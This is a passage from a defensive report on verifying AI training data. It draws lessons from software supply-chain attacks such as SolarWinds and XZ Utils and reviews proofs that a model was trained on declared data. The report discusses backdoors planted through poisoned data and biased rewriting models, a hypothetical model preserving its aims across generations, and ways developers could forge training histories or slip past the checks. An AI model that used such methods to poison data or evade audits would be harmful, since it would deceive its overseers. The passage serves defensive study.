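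These tools cover single files, while a framework called in-toto covers a whole process. The project's owner specifies the steps, their order and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it, and a checker compares the records with the plan.

The SLSA standard (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can trust such records. At the first build level, a record exists, but anyone could forge it. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so users can detect tampering that happens after the build. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from any step its users control, so even an insider would have to exploit a flaw in the service. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025, added levels for source code. The highest requires two trusted people to approve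 every change, including changes made during the review. This stops an insider from acting alone, unless the change looks harmless, but it doesn't stop two insiders who cooperate.

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output. Independent parties can then rebuild the program and compare results, which exposes a compromised build machine. Malicious source code would still go undetected, because every rebuild would include it.

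A bill of materials lists a product's components. The list proves nothing by itself, but when a component turns out to be dangerous, users can check whether their product contains it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe datasets. SPDX 3.0 has fields for how the data were collected and preprocessed, their intended use and their known biases, while CycloneDX can name a dataset's owners, stewards and custodians. The supplier fills in these fields, so the known biases listed are only those the supplier has noticed and is willing to disclose.

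Completeness is a weak point even for software. SLSA requires only a "best-effort" list of the components that went into a build, though a future level may require a complete one.

### One dataset, step by step

A developer might start with a snapshot of a billion web pages, filter it, remove duplicates, have a model rewrite some of the text, and mix the result with data from other sources. The table shows what a careful developer would record.

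| Step | What to hash | What to sign | Checks the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl snapshot | Every page as fetched | Web address and time of each fetch | Identity from then on; origin, but only as far as the website |
| Filter | Filter code and model, kept pages, removed pages | The rule and its threshold | Identity, completeness |
| Deduplication | Kept and removed copies | The rule for choosing a copy, and the processing order | Identity, completeness |
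| Synthetic rewriting | Original text, new text, the rewriting model | The instructions and settings | Identity, origin, some evidence of intent |
| Final mixture | Every part, in training order | Each source's share, and two approvals | Identity, part of completeness |

The crawler's operator hashes the pages into a Merkle tree, signs the root hash and enters it in a public log. Nobody can then alter a stored page without detection, but the hashes also cover anything planted before the crawl, such as a false edit timed to enter a Wikipedia snapshot.

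SLSA's draft *Dependency Provenance* format, written for software packages, shows how a developer might record material from publishers it doesn't know. Each record includes the source, the time of arrival, the hash, the publisher's signature and any admission rules applied. If the publisher never signed the package, the signature is marked "unavailable", which distinguishes a missing signature from one that nobody checked. Nearly every web page would be marked this way. The format's second level also requires a successful check against an expected hash or signature, and a page fetched for the first time usually has neither. Single pages would therefore stay at the lowest level, although an archive signed by the crawler's operator could reach a higher one.

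The processing platform should sign the record of the filtering step, as the build platform does at SLSA's second and third build levels. If the engineer who ran the filter signed it instead, they could change both the output and the record.

A second kind of hash can show that the filter added nothing. Lattice hashing, which Gan and Ghodsi use in Sentry, turns each document into a fingerprint made of numbers and adds the fingerprints up, discarding any overflow. Order doesn't matter, and the totals for separate sets can be added together:

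H(snapshot) = H(kept) + H(removed)

Suppose fingerprints are numbers from 0 to 99, totals keep only their last two digits, and three pages have the fingerprints 37, 85 and 62. They add up to 184, so the snapshot's total is 84. The filter removes the page with fingerprint 85, leaving a total of 99, and 99 + 85 again gives 84. If someone slips in a page with fingerprint 20, the total for the kept pages becomes 19, and 19 + 85 gives 4 instead of 84.

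An auditor must compute these totals from the documents themselves, including the removed ones. Otherwise a dishonest developer could publish whatever total makes the equation balance. The fingerprints must also be much longer than an ordinary hash, because someone who can write many documents could search for a set whose fingerprints cancel out. Sentry's fingerprints are 64 bytes, which is probably too short for text that strangers write.

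Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to attack the filter itself. In a swap, the attacker replaces it with a worse one, which a check against the approved filter's hash would reveal. In a degradation attack, the attacker interferes with the filter's development, for example by poisoning its training data. A hash check wouldn't detect this, because the weakened filter is the one that was approved. The filter's training data therefore need the same records as the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to keep filters secret, so that attackers can't design text to get past them. A developer can keep a filter secret and still be held to account later by publishing only its hash and showing the filter to an auditor.

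An auditor can check a simple filter by rerunning it on a sample of pages. Deduplication is harder to check this way because its result depends on the whole collection. If two pages are identical except for one false sentence, the rule for choosing between copies determines which version the model learns. The auditor therefore needs the rule, the processing order and all the input.

When a model rewrites a document, the output is new text, so its hash no longer matches the source's. The record can only link each new document to its original, the model that rewrote it and the instructions that model received. Those instructions are the best evidence of intent in this chain, because an order to favour one side would appear in them. They don't reveal a bias in the rewriting model itself, which matters because one model's edits accounted for most of the effect of Anthropic's advice dataset.

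The rewriting model's own training data also need checking. A product's SLSA build level doesn't cover its inputs, so a well-documented step can use inputs nobody knows anything about. This is deliberate, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. A high level for the rewriting step would therefore show nothing about the rewriting model.

The final record should include how much of each source goes into the mixture, how often the model will train on it and in what order. The shares matter because even genuine data can be given too much weight, as the ratings behind OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o were. An additive hash isn't enough here because it ignores order, and clean examples can undo poisoned ones that came earlier. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, approval by several people for any change, and regular rehashing.

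Even a perfect record of the data mixture shows only what the developer planned to train on. Proofs of training data address whether the training run used this data and nothing else.

### Systems that already exist

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel, automates much of this record-keeping. It hashes everything that enters or leaves each processing step. Each step runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program and can sign a description of the software running there. Each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can trace the data back through earlier steps. Atlas stores the records in a modified version of Sigstore's log.

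Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. Storing earlier results and checking components in parallel cut verification time by up to half. These preliminary figures come from fine-tuning two kinds of small model (BERT, a text model, and a search-ranking model), so they don't measure the system's overhead across thousands of processors. Users have to trust the hardware, the log's operator and whoever checks the records. Atlas doesn't address physical attacks on the hardware, and when the paper appeared its protection did not fully cover graphics processors, where most training computation happens.

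Spoczynski and colleagues consider that dishonest suppliers may not declare what they used, and expect the log to reveal this. This works only for steps that run under Atlas. If someone edits a file on another computer first, Atlas will accurately record the edited file as an input.

Sentry makes the checks fast enough to run whenever data are loaded. It hashes data on the graphics processor and keeps a running total for each supplier, so it can check several signed datasets even after training software has shuffled them together. Gan and Ghodsi tested it on 50,000 small images and about 40,000 short texts. Authentication fell from 41% of the data-loading time on an ordinary processor to 13% with Sentry for the images, and from 76% to 5% for the texts.

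They also report hashing models up to 269 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. That figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. For the more common SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the same graphics card was at most 30 times faster. Checking signatures from 128 suppliers took 128 milliseconds. If the time grows in proportion, a million signatures would take about 17 minutes, so the difficulty with web text is that almost nobody signs it.

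In pretraining, Sentry might not detect altered data until the model has already learned from it. Sentry can compare a supplier's total with the signed one only after loading all of that supplier's data, and developers often train on most of their web text only once. Dividing the data into small, separately signed pieces would reduce the delay.

Model signing is the most widely adopted of these systems. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025 for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it puts the hashes of all a model's files into one list and signs the list. The list can include datasets, but fields for the sources of training data were still only planned.

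According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also reports work to integrate the format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. These signatures protect a model on its way to the user. NVIDIA signs just before publication, and CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends a signature at each point. NVIDIA's examples of signed models include Meta's Llama 3.1. Checking its signature confirms that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but does not verify the text Meta trained on.

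### Content credentials

Content credentials trace data closer to its original author. Their standard, C2PA, was designed for photographs and other media. A signed manifest records who made a file, when and how, and which earlier files it was made from (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). Some cameras and image generators now attach these manifests automatically.

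A hash ties the manifest to the file, so cropping a photograph breaks the connection. Editing software can sign the new version, but then users have to trust that software. Text would have the same problem, because a developer who extracts an article from a web page changes the file. C2PA also allows looser ties, such as watermarks or fingerprints, which can be used to identify altered copies. These could help developers find copies of state media articles on unofficial sites. But a credential only identifies the publisher, so a state news agency could honestly sign slanted articles.

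Cryptographers can also prove that someone edited a file only in permitted ways, without revealing the original. An early system needed about five minutes for a 128-by-128-pixel picture, while a later one handles certain edits to very large pictures in under a second. Balan and colleagues found little comparable work on the steps that turn raw data into training data. They suggest proving that an AI filter ran correctly on each item, and cite a proving time of 46 seconds for nanoGPT, a very small language model. At that speed, separate proofs for 260 million documents would take one machine about 380 years.

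### Where the analogy breaks

Under SLSA, software provenance starts at the source, defined as material "directly authored or reviewed by persons", and goes no further back. A web corpus has no equivalent starting point, because although people wrote much of it, nobody the developer trusts has reviewed it. For two people to each spend a minute on every one of 260 million documents would take more than 4,000 years of full-time work.

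Review is also less effective for data than for code. A programmer can often work out what a changed line of code does by reading it or asking its author, but a reader can't work out how a document will affect a model. The number sequences that gave models a preference for cats are an example.

Users of a program can usually define a correct copy as one built from the project's official source code by its usual process, and SLSA's checks depend on this expectation. But the web has no official version to compare a crawl with, and two honest developers who filter the same snapshot will produce different datasets. A hash can show that a dataset differs from an earlier copy, but not which of the two is better.

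People who write training data are also harder to hold accountable than programmers. SLSA doesn't require legal names, because a programmer who has used the same pseudonym for years has a reputation to lose. Most people who write web pages or comments have no lasting identity that a model developer could learn to trust or distrust. The developer also can't realistically require signatures, as a software project can, because excluding unsigned web pages would leave almost nothing to train on.

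The analogy holds much better for post-training data. People under contract write it to someone's instructions, and the files are small. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every one of 5,000 example answers, the review would take about 1,700 hours, which a large developer can pay for. Suppliers could also borrow countersigning from software registries. McCann proposes that the publisher sign a package and the registry add a second signature on accepting it. If a data supplier signed each file when its workers finished it, and the developer countersigned on delivery, investigators of a breach like Mercor's could tell whether anyone had changed a file in between.

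## Software supply-chain failures and what they show

The tools that data handlers can borrow from software have a mixed record. Attackers have got malicious programs past digital signatures, public review and signed build records, and each of these failures could also happen with training data.

### SolarWinds: altered before signing

The company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. In 2020, customers installed Orion updates containing a backdoor, which in ordinary software means a hidden way into a computer. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from the US government's audit office (GAO), attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders practised with test code before they began inserting the backdoor in February 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update.

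Customers relied on the digital signature on each update. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that SolarWinds signed one of the backdoored files on 24 March 2020. The signature was genuine because the attackers had changed the program before SolarWinds signed it. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, malware on the company's build server replaced one source file when the server began compiling Orion and restored the original afterwards, so a developer who inspected the source code before or after a build would have found nothing wrong.

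FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own company. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) describes an alert in late November 2020 that someone had registered a second phone on an employee's account to receive login codes. The employee had not done so. More than 100 staff joined the investigation, and after running out of other leads, they took the SolarWinds software apart. They went through 18,000 files and over a million lines of low-level code, according to Breaking Defense's *Why Was the SolarWinds Campaign So Difficult to Detect* (2021). FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December, nearly nine months after SolarWinds had signed the file.

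The equivalent attack on training data would be for an insider to swap a file after colleagues approve the data mixture, then restore it once the training run has read it. Hashes taken before and after the run would match the approved ones. Sentry hashes the data as the training software loads it, which would reveal the swap, though perhaps only after the model had learned from the altered text.

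SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* says the company chose a different remedy: it made its builds reproducible and now also runs every build job in a second environment with no internet connection. A data team could likewise run its filters and deduplication on two separate systems and compare the root hashes.

Manipulation of an AI model would be much harder to discover the way FireEye discovered the backdoor. FireEye was monitoring its logins when the attackers used the backdoor to enter its network, and it traced the intrusion to the software. A model with a planted political slant would not produce a comparable warning. FireEye could also tell when it had found the cause, because an expert can read malicious code and see what it does, whereas nobody can yet read a model's parameters that way.

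### XZ Utils: a trusted contributor

XZ Utils is a free compression toolkit built into many Linux systems. For years, an unpaid volunteer named Lasse Collin did most of the work on it. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan joined him. Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement in October 2021 and many useful ones after that. Other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project over. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and first published a release in March 2023. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers without logging in.

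The project's source code was public, its releases were signed, and a Google service automatically tested it for bugs. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) traces how the attacker, Jia Tan, got past these safeguards. The signatures did not help, because Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer. Jia Tan also asked Google to stop testing a feature that the backdoor would later need, and Google agreed because it lets maintainers decide what the service tests.

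The xz backdoor went unnoticed in public source code for two reasons. The attacker hid most of it in compressed test files, which reviewers rarely examine. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the script that activated it was only in the release archives, not in the public repository. Maintainers often add files when they package a release, so an extra script did not look suspicious.

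Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor because failed remote logins on his system had slowed from 0.3 seconds to 0.8 and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. By then, the malicious versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

A data supplier could be deceived in the same way. A rater might do excellent work for two years, be promoted to reviewer or author of the rating instructions, and only then begin to slant them. Test questions with known answers would have revealed no problem during those two years.

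Lins and colleagues suggest requiring a second person to approve each change, but that might not have stopped the backdoor. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen, with no other online presence, proposed a change that the backdoor later depended on. Collin reworked it before Jia Tan merged it. The change plausibly improved speed, so an honest reviewer had no reason to refuse it. One attacker with two accounts could also appear to satisfy a two-person rule. Lins and colleagues therefore also suggest checking the identity of anyone promoted to maintainer, but concede that attackers can steal an identity or bribe its owner.

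The intent behind a code change can remain unclear even in hindsight. Lins and colleagues can't say whether a suspicious change that Jia Tan made to another project in 2021 was part of the attack. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a software-engineering analysis of the case, leaves open whether some contributions were genuine. If experts can't determine the intent behind a line of code after a notorious attack, they are unlikely to determine it for a single preference label.

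Public datasets can have the same mismatch between release and source. They often come with the script that supposedly produced them, but reading the script won't reveal text that someone added to the downloadable file afterwards. Two operating-system projects, Arch Linux and Haiku, responded to the XZ attack by building from the public repository instead of the release archive. A developer could similarly rerun a dataset's script, but only if the publisher kept the original web pages, because the live web changes too much for a fresh download to match.

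The attacker hid the backdoor in test files. According to the project's notes, people had made many of these files by hand, so there was no simpler source from which to regenerate and check them. Almost all training data, including web pages and example answers, also lack such a source.

Comparing versions can still reduce how much has to be read. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 read summaries of the differences between a clean and a backdoored version of the XZ library, and correctly flagged the new version as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini missed the backdoor when it worked from its own summaries. The attack was already famous, so GPT-5 may have recognised it. A model could also read only the changes between two versions of a post-training dataset, which are far fewer than the examples in it. The method helps less with a new web crawl, where nearly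 everything may have changed.

### TanStack: accurate records of a hijacked build

Google describes a series of large attacks on open-source software in 2025 and the first half of 2026. One of them hit TanStack, a family of free libraries for building websites. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. These versions stole passwords and keys from machines that installed them, then tried to infect other packages the victims maintained. The malware reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

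Each malicious TanStack version carried a signed record naming the right repository and the right release process. Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, described these records as valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) accepts that the signatures were valid but places the build platform at only Level 2, which doesn't require the isolation that Level 3 does. Code from an outsider's proposed change reached a cache that the real release process later loaded, allowing it to publish under the project's identity.

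The records were therefore accurate, and a user who required the expected builder and repository would have accepted the packages. The warning sign was that new versions had appeared even though both release runs had failed their tests. TanStack had no alarm for this, and outside researchers raised the alert about half an hour after the first malicious version came out. TanStack considers the failed tests lucky, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours.

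A data-processing cluster has the same weakness if its jobs share intermediate files. Someone could insert text into a shared file, and the platform would still accurately record the approved filter's run and its output hash. Isolating the jobs would prevent this. An auditor could also detect the inserted text after a filtering step by recomputing the additive hashes, but not after a step in which a model rewrites the text.

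The attack reached OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It found no altered software and no misuse of the stolen credentials.

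OpenAI was already introducing a minimum age for new packages and software to check their provenance, but the two devices did not yet have the new settings. A provenance check alone would probably have accepted these packages. The waiting period would have blocked them, because researchers reported them so quickly. Developers could easily impose a similar delay on new web crawls and contractors' files, but it helps only if someone examines the material in the meantime. Security firms scan new software packages within minutes, but no comparable industry scans new web pages for attempts to change a model's values.

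### When the tool itself is compromised

All three attacks left malicious code in files where an expert could find it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described an attack that leaves no trace in the source code. It uses the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson's altered compiler recognises the system's login program and adds a secret password when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this alteration, so he added a second, which makes the compiler insert both whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. He could then delete both from the source, and every later compiler built with the altered one would still contain them.

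David A. Wheeler developed a reply in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, which he called diverse double-compiling. Let C be the compiler under suspicion, S its published source, and T a second compiler from an unrelated source. The checker makes two translations:

A = T(S), then B = A(S)

A and C contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if C has not been tampered with, both are translations of S and must behave the same way, so they must produce identical output when they compile S. C was built by compiling S with C itself, so B, which was built by compiling S with A, should match C bit for bit. If C contains Thompson's trap, B will differ unless T contains a matching trap. The method requires reproducible compilation, and someone still has to read S, since a match shows only that C corresponds to S.

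Models that write, filter or rate their successors' training data are in a similar position to Thompson's compiler. A developer can publish admirable instructions, have a biased model carry them out, and train the next model on the result. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through text in which no reader can see it. So Thompson's warning applies here too, and inspecting the instructions isn't enough when the model that carries them out may be compromised.

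A compiler's trap copies itself perfectly, but inheritance is much less reliable in models because a successor has to learn the trait again from data that also contain much else. If each generation kept 80% of a bias, about a third would remain after five generations, and if each kept half, about 3% would remain. No study described above has measured this over several generations. A model that deliberately tried to preserve its aims might keep more of them than these figures suggest.

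Wheeler's exact comparison doesn't work here either, because two honest models given the same instructions will write different text. Ratings and filtering decisions are easier to compare. Suppose a developer's usual judge and an unrelated model disagree on 10% of 100,000 preference pairs. If the usual judge has a hidden bias that reverses half of its verdicts on one subject with 2,000 pairs, disagreement rises to about 50% on that subject but only to 10.8% across the whole dataset. The developer therefore has to compare the judges subject by subject.

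For written data, a developer could have two unrelated models rewrite the same documents, train a small model on each version, and compare the small models' views. A large difference would show that the two writers have different slants, but not which one someone had tampered with. Agreement would be weaker evidence than Wheeler's match, because language models learn from much of the same web text and from one another's output, so two of them may share a slant. Tice and colleagues used six models from several companies to write invented documents, but coming from different companies doesn't make the models' dispositions independent.

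### What the records were good for

The discoveries of all three attacks began with an unfamiliar phone, slow logins and outside researchers examining new packages, not with a failed signature or attestation. But records made the later investigations much faster. TanStack checked all 295 of its packages and listed every malicious version within about an hour of starting its response. The public history of XZ Utils let Cox reconstruct more than two years of the attacker's activity within days.

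The cases also provide little evidence of how often good safeguards fail. SolarWinds introduced its reproducible builds and signed record of every build step only after the attack. XZ's maintainers uploaded release archives by hand, and no trusted service confirmed that the archives matched the public source. If Linux distributors had accepted only archives built automatically from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the activating script in the repository, where everyone could read it. According to SLSA, a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked the route TanStack's attackers used.

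Postmortems also leave out attackers who gave up when they met a signature check, which creates a selection effect. Even Level 2 stops someone from registering an impostor package and forging evidence that it came from the real project. The comparable benefit for data would be preventing a stranger from passing off an altered dataset as the original.

### What recovery costs

Cleaning up after bad software is often slow, even when the software is withdrawn quickly. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company, which makes monitoring software, finished its internal investigation on 27 May, 16 days after the attack.

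| Case | Time from malicious release to discovery | First remedy | Longer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Nearly nine months | FireEye published ways to detect the backdoor the day after telling SolarWinds | Customers had to search for intruders already inside their networks |
| XZ Utils | 33 days | Debian, a major Linux distributor, restored an older version the same day | Debian rebuilt its build machines |
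| TanStack | About half an hour | Maintainers began marking the bad versions about 70 minutes later | OpenAI replaced certificates; Grafana Labs investigated for 16 days |

Even in the quickest withdrawal, TanStack could delete almost none of the affected packages itself, because other packages depended on them and the package registry's rules therefore blocked deletion. Its maintainers had to wait for the registry's staff, so the malware stayed available for hours longer.

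A developer that still has the previous model can also withdraw the new one quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Producing a clean version of the new model is harder. If a contractor's example answers were poisoned, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat the later stages. This may be expensive, because commercial developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the pretraining.

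Poisoned pretraining data are far harder to remove. Developers save snapshots during training, but if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the first will appear, on average, after only 0.4% of it. Restarting from a clean snapshot would then typically mean repeating more than 99% of the training. A developer might risk using a snapshot from 40% of the way through, after the model had been trained on about 100 of the documents. That was too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but fewer may be enough to plant other behaviours. The developer would also need a record of the order in which the data were used.

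Correcting the finished model is cheaper than retraining it, and can work well once investigators know what the attacker planted, as it did with the language-switching backdoor. But removing the known behaviour doesn't show that the poisoned data had no other effect. Buyers and regulators might therefore reasonably ask for a retrained model, whereas few software customers would ask a company to rewrite a program from scratch after it removed one malicious file.

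The damage can also spread to later models. Debian rebuilt its build machines, presumably in case the XZ malware had infected them. A developer that discovered a poisoned model would similarly have to find everything the model had written, filtered or rated for its successors. If nobody recorded which model produced each example, the developer might have to discard all the synthetic data from that period. Removing a suspect source before training starts is easier, because the developer loses only the excluded text and the time it takes to process the data again.

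## Tests of proofs that a model was trained on the declared data

Signed records can show which dataset a developer approved for training, but the developer could still train on another one or add a few undeclared batches. This completeness problem is hardest to solve when the suspect is the developer, who controls the machines. Several groups have tried to make the training run itself checkable.

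### What a proof has to do

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem in terms of a prover and a checker. The prover, usually the developer, trains a model, then names a dataset, the declared data, and tries to convince the checker that training on it produced the model's weights (its parameters). The evidence is a transcript, which contains the data in training order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

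The checker tests the transcript and accepts or rejects it. A protocol is a valid proof of training data if

P(checker accepts an honest transcript) ≥ 1 − δ₁

P(checker rejects a false transcript) ≥ 1 − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are small. The second condition must hold for every false transcript that anyone could feasibly compute, including a prover who spends more computing power on the forgery than on the training. Choi and colleagues don't claim to meet this standard. They offer a set of tests that make cheating harder, and say that none of them is provably robust.

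The obvious test is to repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The repeated run would also end with slightly different weights, even if the developer had declared the data honestly, because graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs and rounding makes the total depend on that order.

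### Forged histories

Jia and colleagues proposed an earlier scheme, proof of learning, in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The owner presents checkpoints saved during training, and the checker reruns the training between some of them, prioritizing the intervals where the weights changed most. A thief who has only the final weights has no earlier checkpoints to present. The scheme was meant to stop only forgers who use less computing power than the original training took, since anyone willing to use more could train a model themselves.

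Other researchers soon found ways to forge a training history with little computation. A forger can choose starting weights close to the final ones and claim they were random, which leaves little training to fake. A forger can also add noise to training examples, or put real examples in a special order, so that each step moves the weights in a chosen direction. A third method is to join the start of one run to the end of another and invent checkpoints in between to make the transition look gradual.

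A thief can forge a training history to claim someone else's model. A developer can also forge one to make it appear that a model trained on poisoned data was trained on a clean dataset. In 2022 Kong and colleagues showed on small networks that forged transcripts can support false claims about the training set.

### Replay, memorization and a fixed order

Choi and colleagues combine three tools against such forgeries. The most reliable is replay. The checker starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data declared for the next segment and gets new weights Ŵᵢ. The checker then compares these with the declared checkpoint Wᵢ:

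error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The numerator measures how far apart the two results are, and the denominator measures how far the weights moved during the segment. The check fails if the error exceeds a tolerance, which must allow for hardware noise. A change to the weights within the tolerance will pass, and Choi and colleagues warn that someone could insert a backdoor this way.

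Replay costs as much as the original training of the segment, so the checker can afford it for only a few segments. A cheaper test can cover all of them. It relies on the tendency of language models to do slightly better on text they have just seen than on similar text they haven't. For a text d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

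Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Memorization of a text d, written M, is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on d, so if those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, M is 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, memorization of a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. A checker can therefore sample 1% of each segment's data and test whether memorization jumps at the declared time. Invented checkpoints show no such jump. If the declared history joins checkpoints from separate training runs, memorization of the earlier segments ends abruptly at the join.

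The same measurements give an upper bound on how much declared data the developer skipped. About a tenth of skipped texts should fall in the lowest tenth of memorization jumps for held-out texts, because the model trained on neither group. If only 2% of a segment's declared texts fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment's declared texts. The true share is probably lower, because some texts that the model did train on also fall in that range.

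The third tool prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient order. The developer must compute a seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Public random-number generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the training order. Changing one character of one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order. Nobody can craft an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because nobody knows what the weights will be when training reaches that example. This rule should also stop the backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in rigged random weights, since the trainer no longer draws those weights.

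To check the order, the checker takes texts declared for one segment and counts how many have a larger memorization jump than the median training text. If the declared order is false, each text has an even chance of exceeding the median, so a count of 60 or more out of 100 would occur only about 3% of the time. Pooling many segments makes the evidence much stronger.

### What a cheap check misses

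The memorization and order tests require computing the loss on four samples, each 1% as large as the data. Computing the loss on a text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the tests take about 1.3% of the compute used for training (4 × 1% ÷ 3), not counting replays.

Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses this little computation is nearly certain to miss a difference of a few data points. The memorization test can't detect additions, because the checker can't measure the model's memory of a text they don't have. Replay does reveal additions if the checker picks the segment that contains them. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added 5% more data, all of it computer code, to a single segment. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, which would lead a checker to replay it, and the replay didn't match.

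A segment in that experiment had about 490 million tokens, and the addition was roughly 25 million. The gibberish backdoor in the pretraining experiments needed about 420,000 tokens, a sixtieth as many. A developer could also hide the unusual movement by leaving out some declared data to make room for the additions. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

Checking the proof also requires a great deal of openness, because the checker gets the data, the weights and the code. The checker needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

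### A record of every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer's own machines do the replays and produce a certificate that anyone can check with little computation. As training runs, a program records a hash of the batch at every step, along with fingerprints of the weights before and after the step and of the optimiser's state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps). The program signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove or rewrite a step later.

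After each step, the program uses a random number computed from the record to choose whether to replay that step, with a 1% chance in the experiments. By then the developer has committed to the step's result and can't change it. To replay a step, the program restores the earlier state, runs the declared training code on the declared batch and compares the results. It also limits the size of the training code, because code with a dataset hidden inside it could teach the model things that never appear in a batch.

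The fingerprint has to be fast enough to compute at every step. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns, then hash the much smaller result. A secret change δ to a row of θ leaves the fingerprint intact only if

δQ = 0

If Q has l columns, this is possible only when δ alters at least l + 1 entries of the row. An attacker therefore can't alter just a few weights without changing the fingerprint.

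The record also contains hashes of every short run of tokens in the training data. Someone who has a particular text can use these hashes to check whether the model trained on it. For example, an auditor could confirm that the training data included a promised safety dataset or excluded a known set of propaganda articles. The hashes match only exact wording, so the check would not detect a paraphrase of an excluded article.

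Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for the largest model, which they split across two processors. Those timings cover 100 million tokens of training, a small part of a normal pretraining run. The system was almost certain to catch hidden additions, omissions and substitutions at doses that earlier research had found effective, but Liu and Sharma had spread these changes evenly over the run.

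These odds understate how well the record protects a developer against tampering by its own staff. Like Sentry, the program hashes the text that the model reads, so comparing the hashes with the approved dataset exposes a swapped file even if no step is replayed. Replay is needed only to catch someone who can also falsify the record.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- Nobody can forge, copy or alter the recording program, although it runs on a machine that the suspected developer controls. Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscation, which scrambles the code to hide its keys.
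- The checker registers every run in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure.
- The checker has the starting weights and can tell whether anything is hidden in them.
- The hashes and signatures are secure.

The first assumption is the weakest. The program shares parts of its software environment with the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection there "best-effort". They did not have the program professionally audited for security. The AI model Kimi K3, given a copy of the program and eight hours, failed to produce a false certificate. A developer with a large budget and a strong motive would be a much harder test. In principle, cryptographic proofs could replace the obfuscated program, but they would require much more computation.

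### The odds of catching hidden steps

If the program replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes an undeclared step, the chance of catching at least one of k undeclared steps is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the program has about a 92% chance of catching a developer who hides 250 steps. A developer would have to hide that many after adding 250 undeclared documents if each landed in a different batch. The chance falls to 39% for 50 hidden steps and 1% for a single hidden step.

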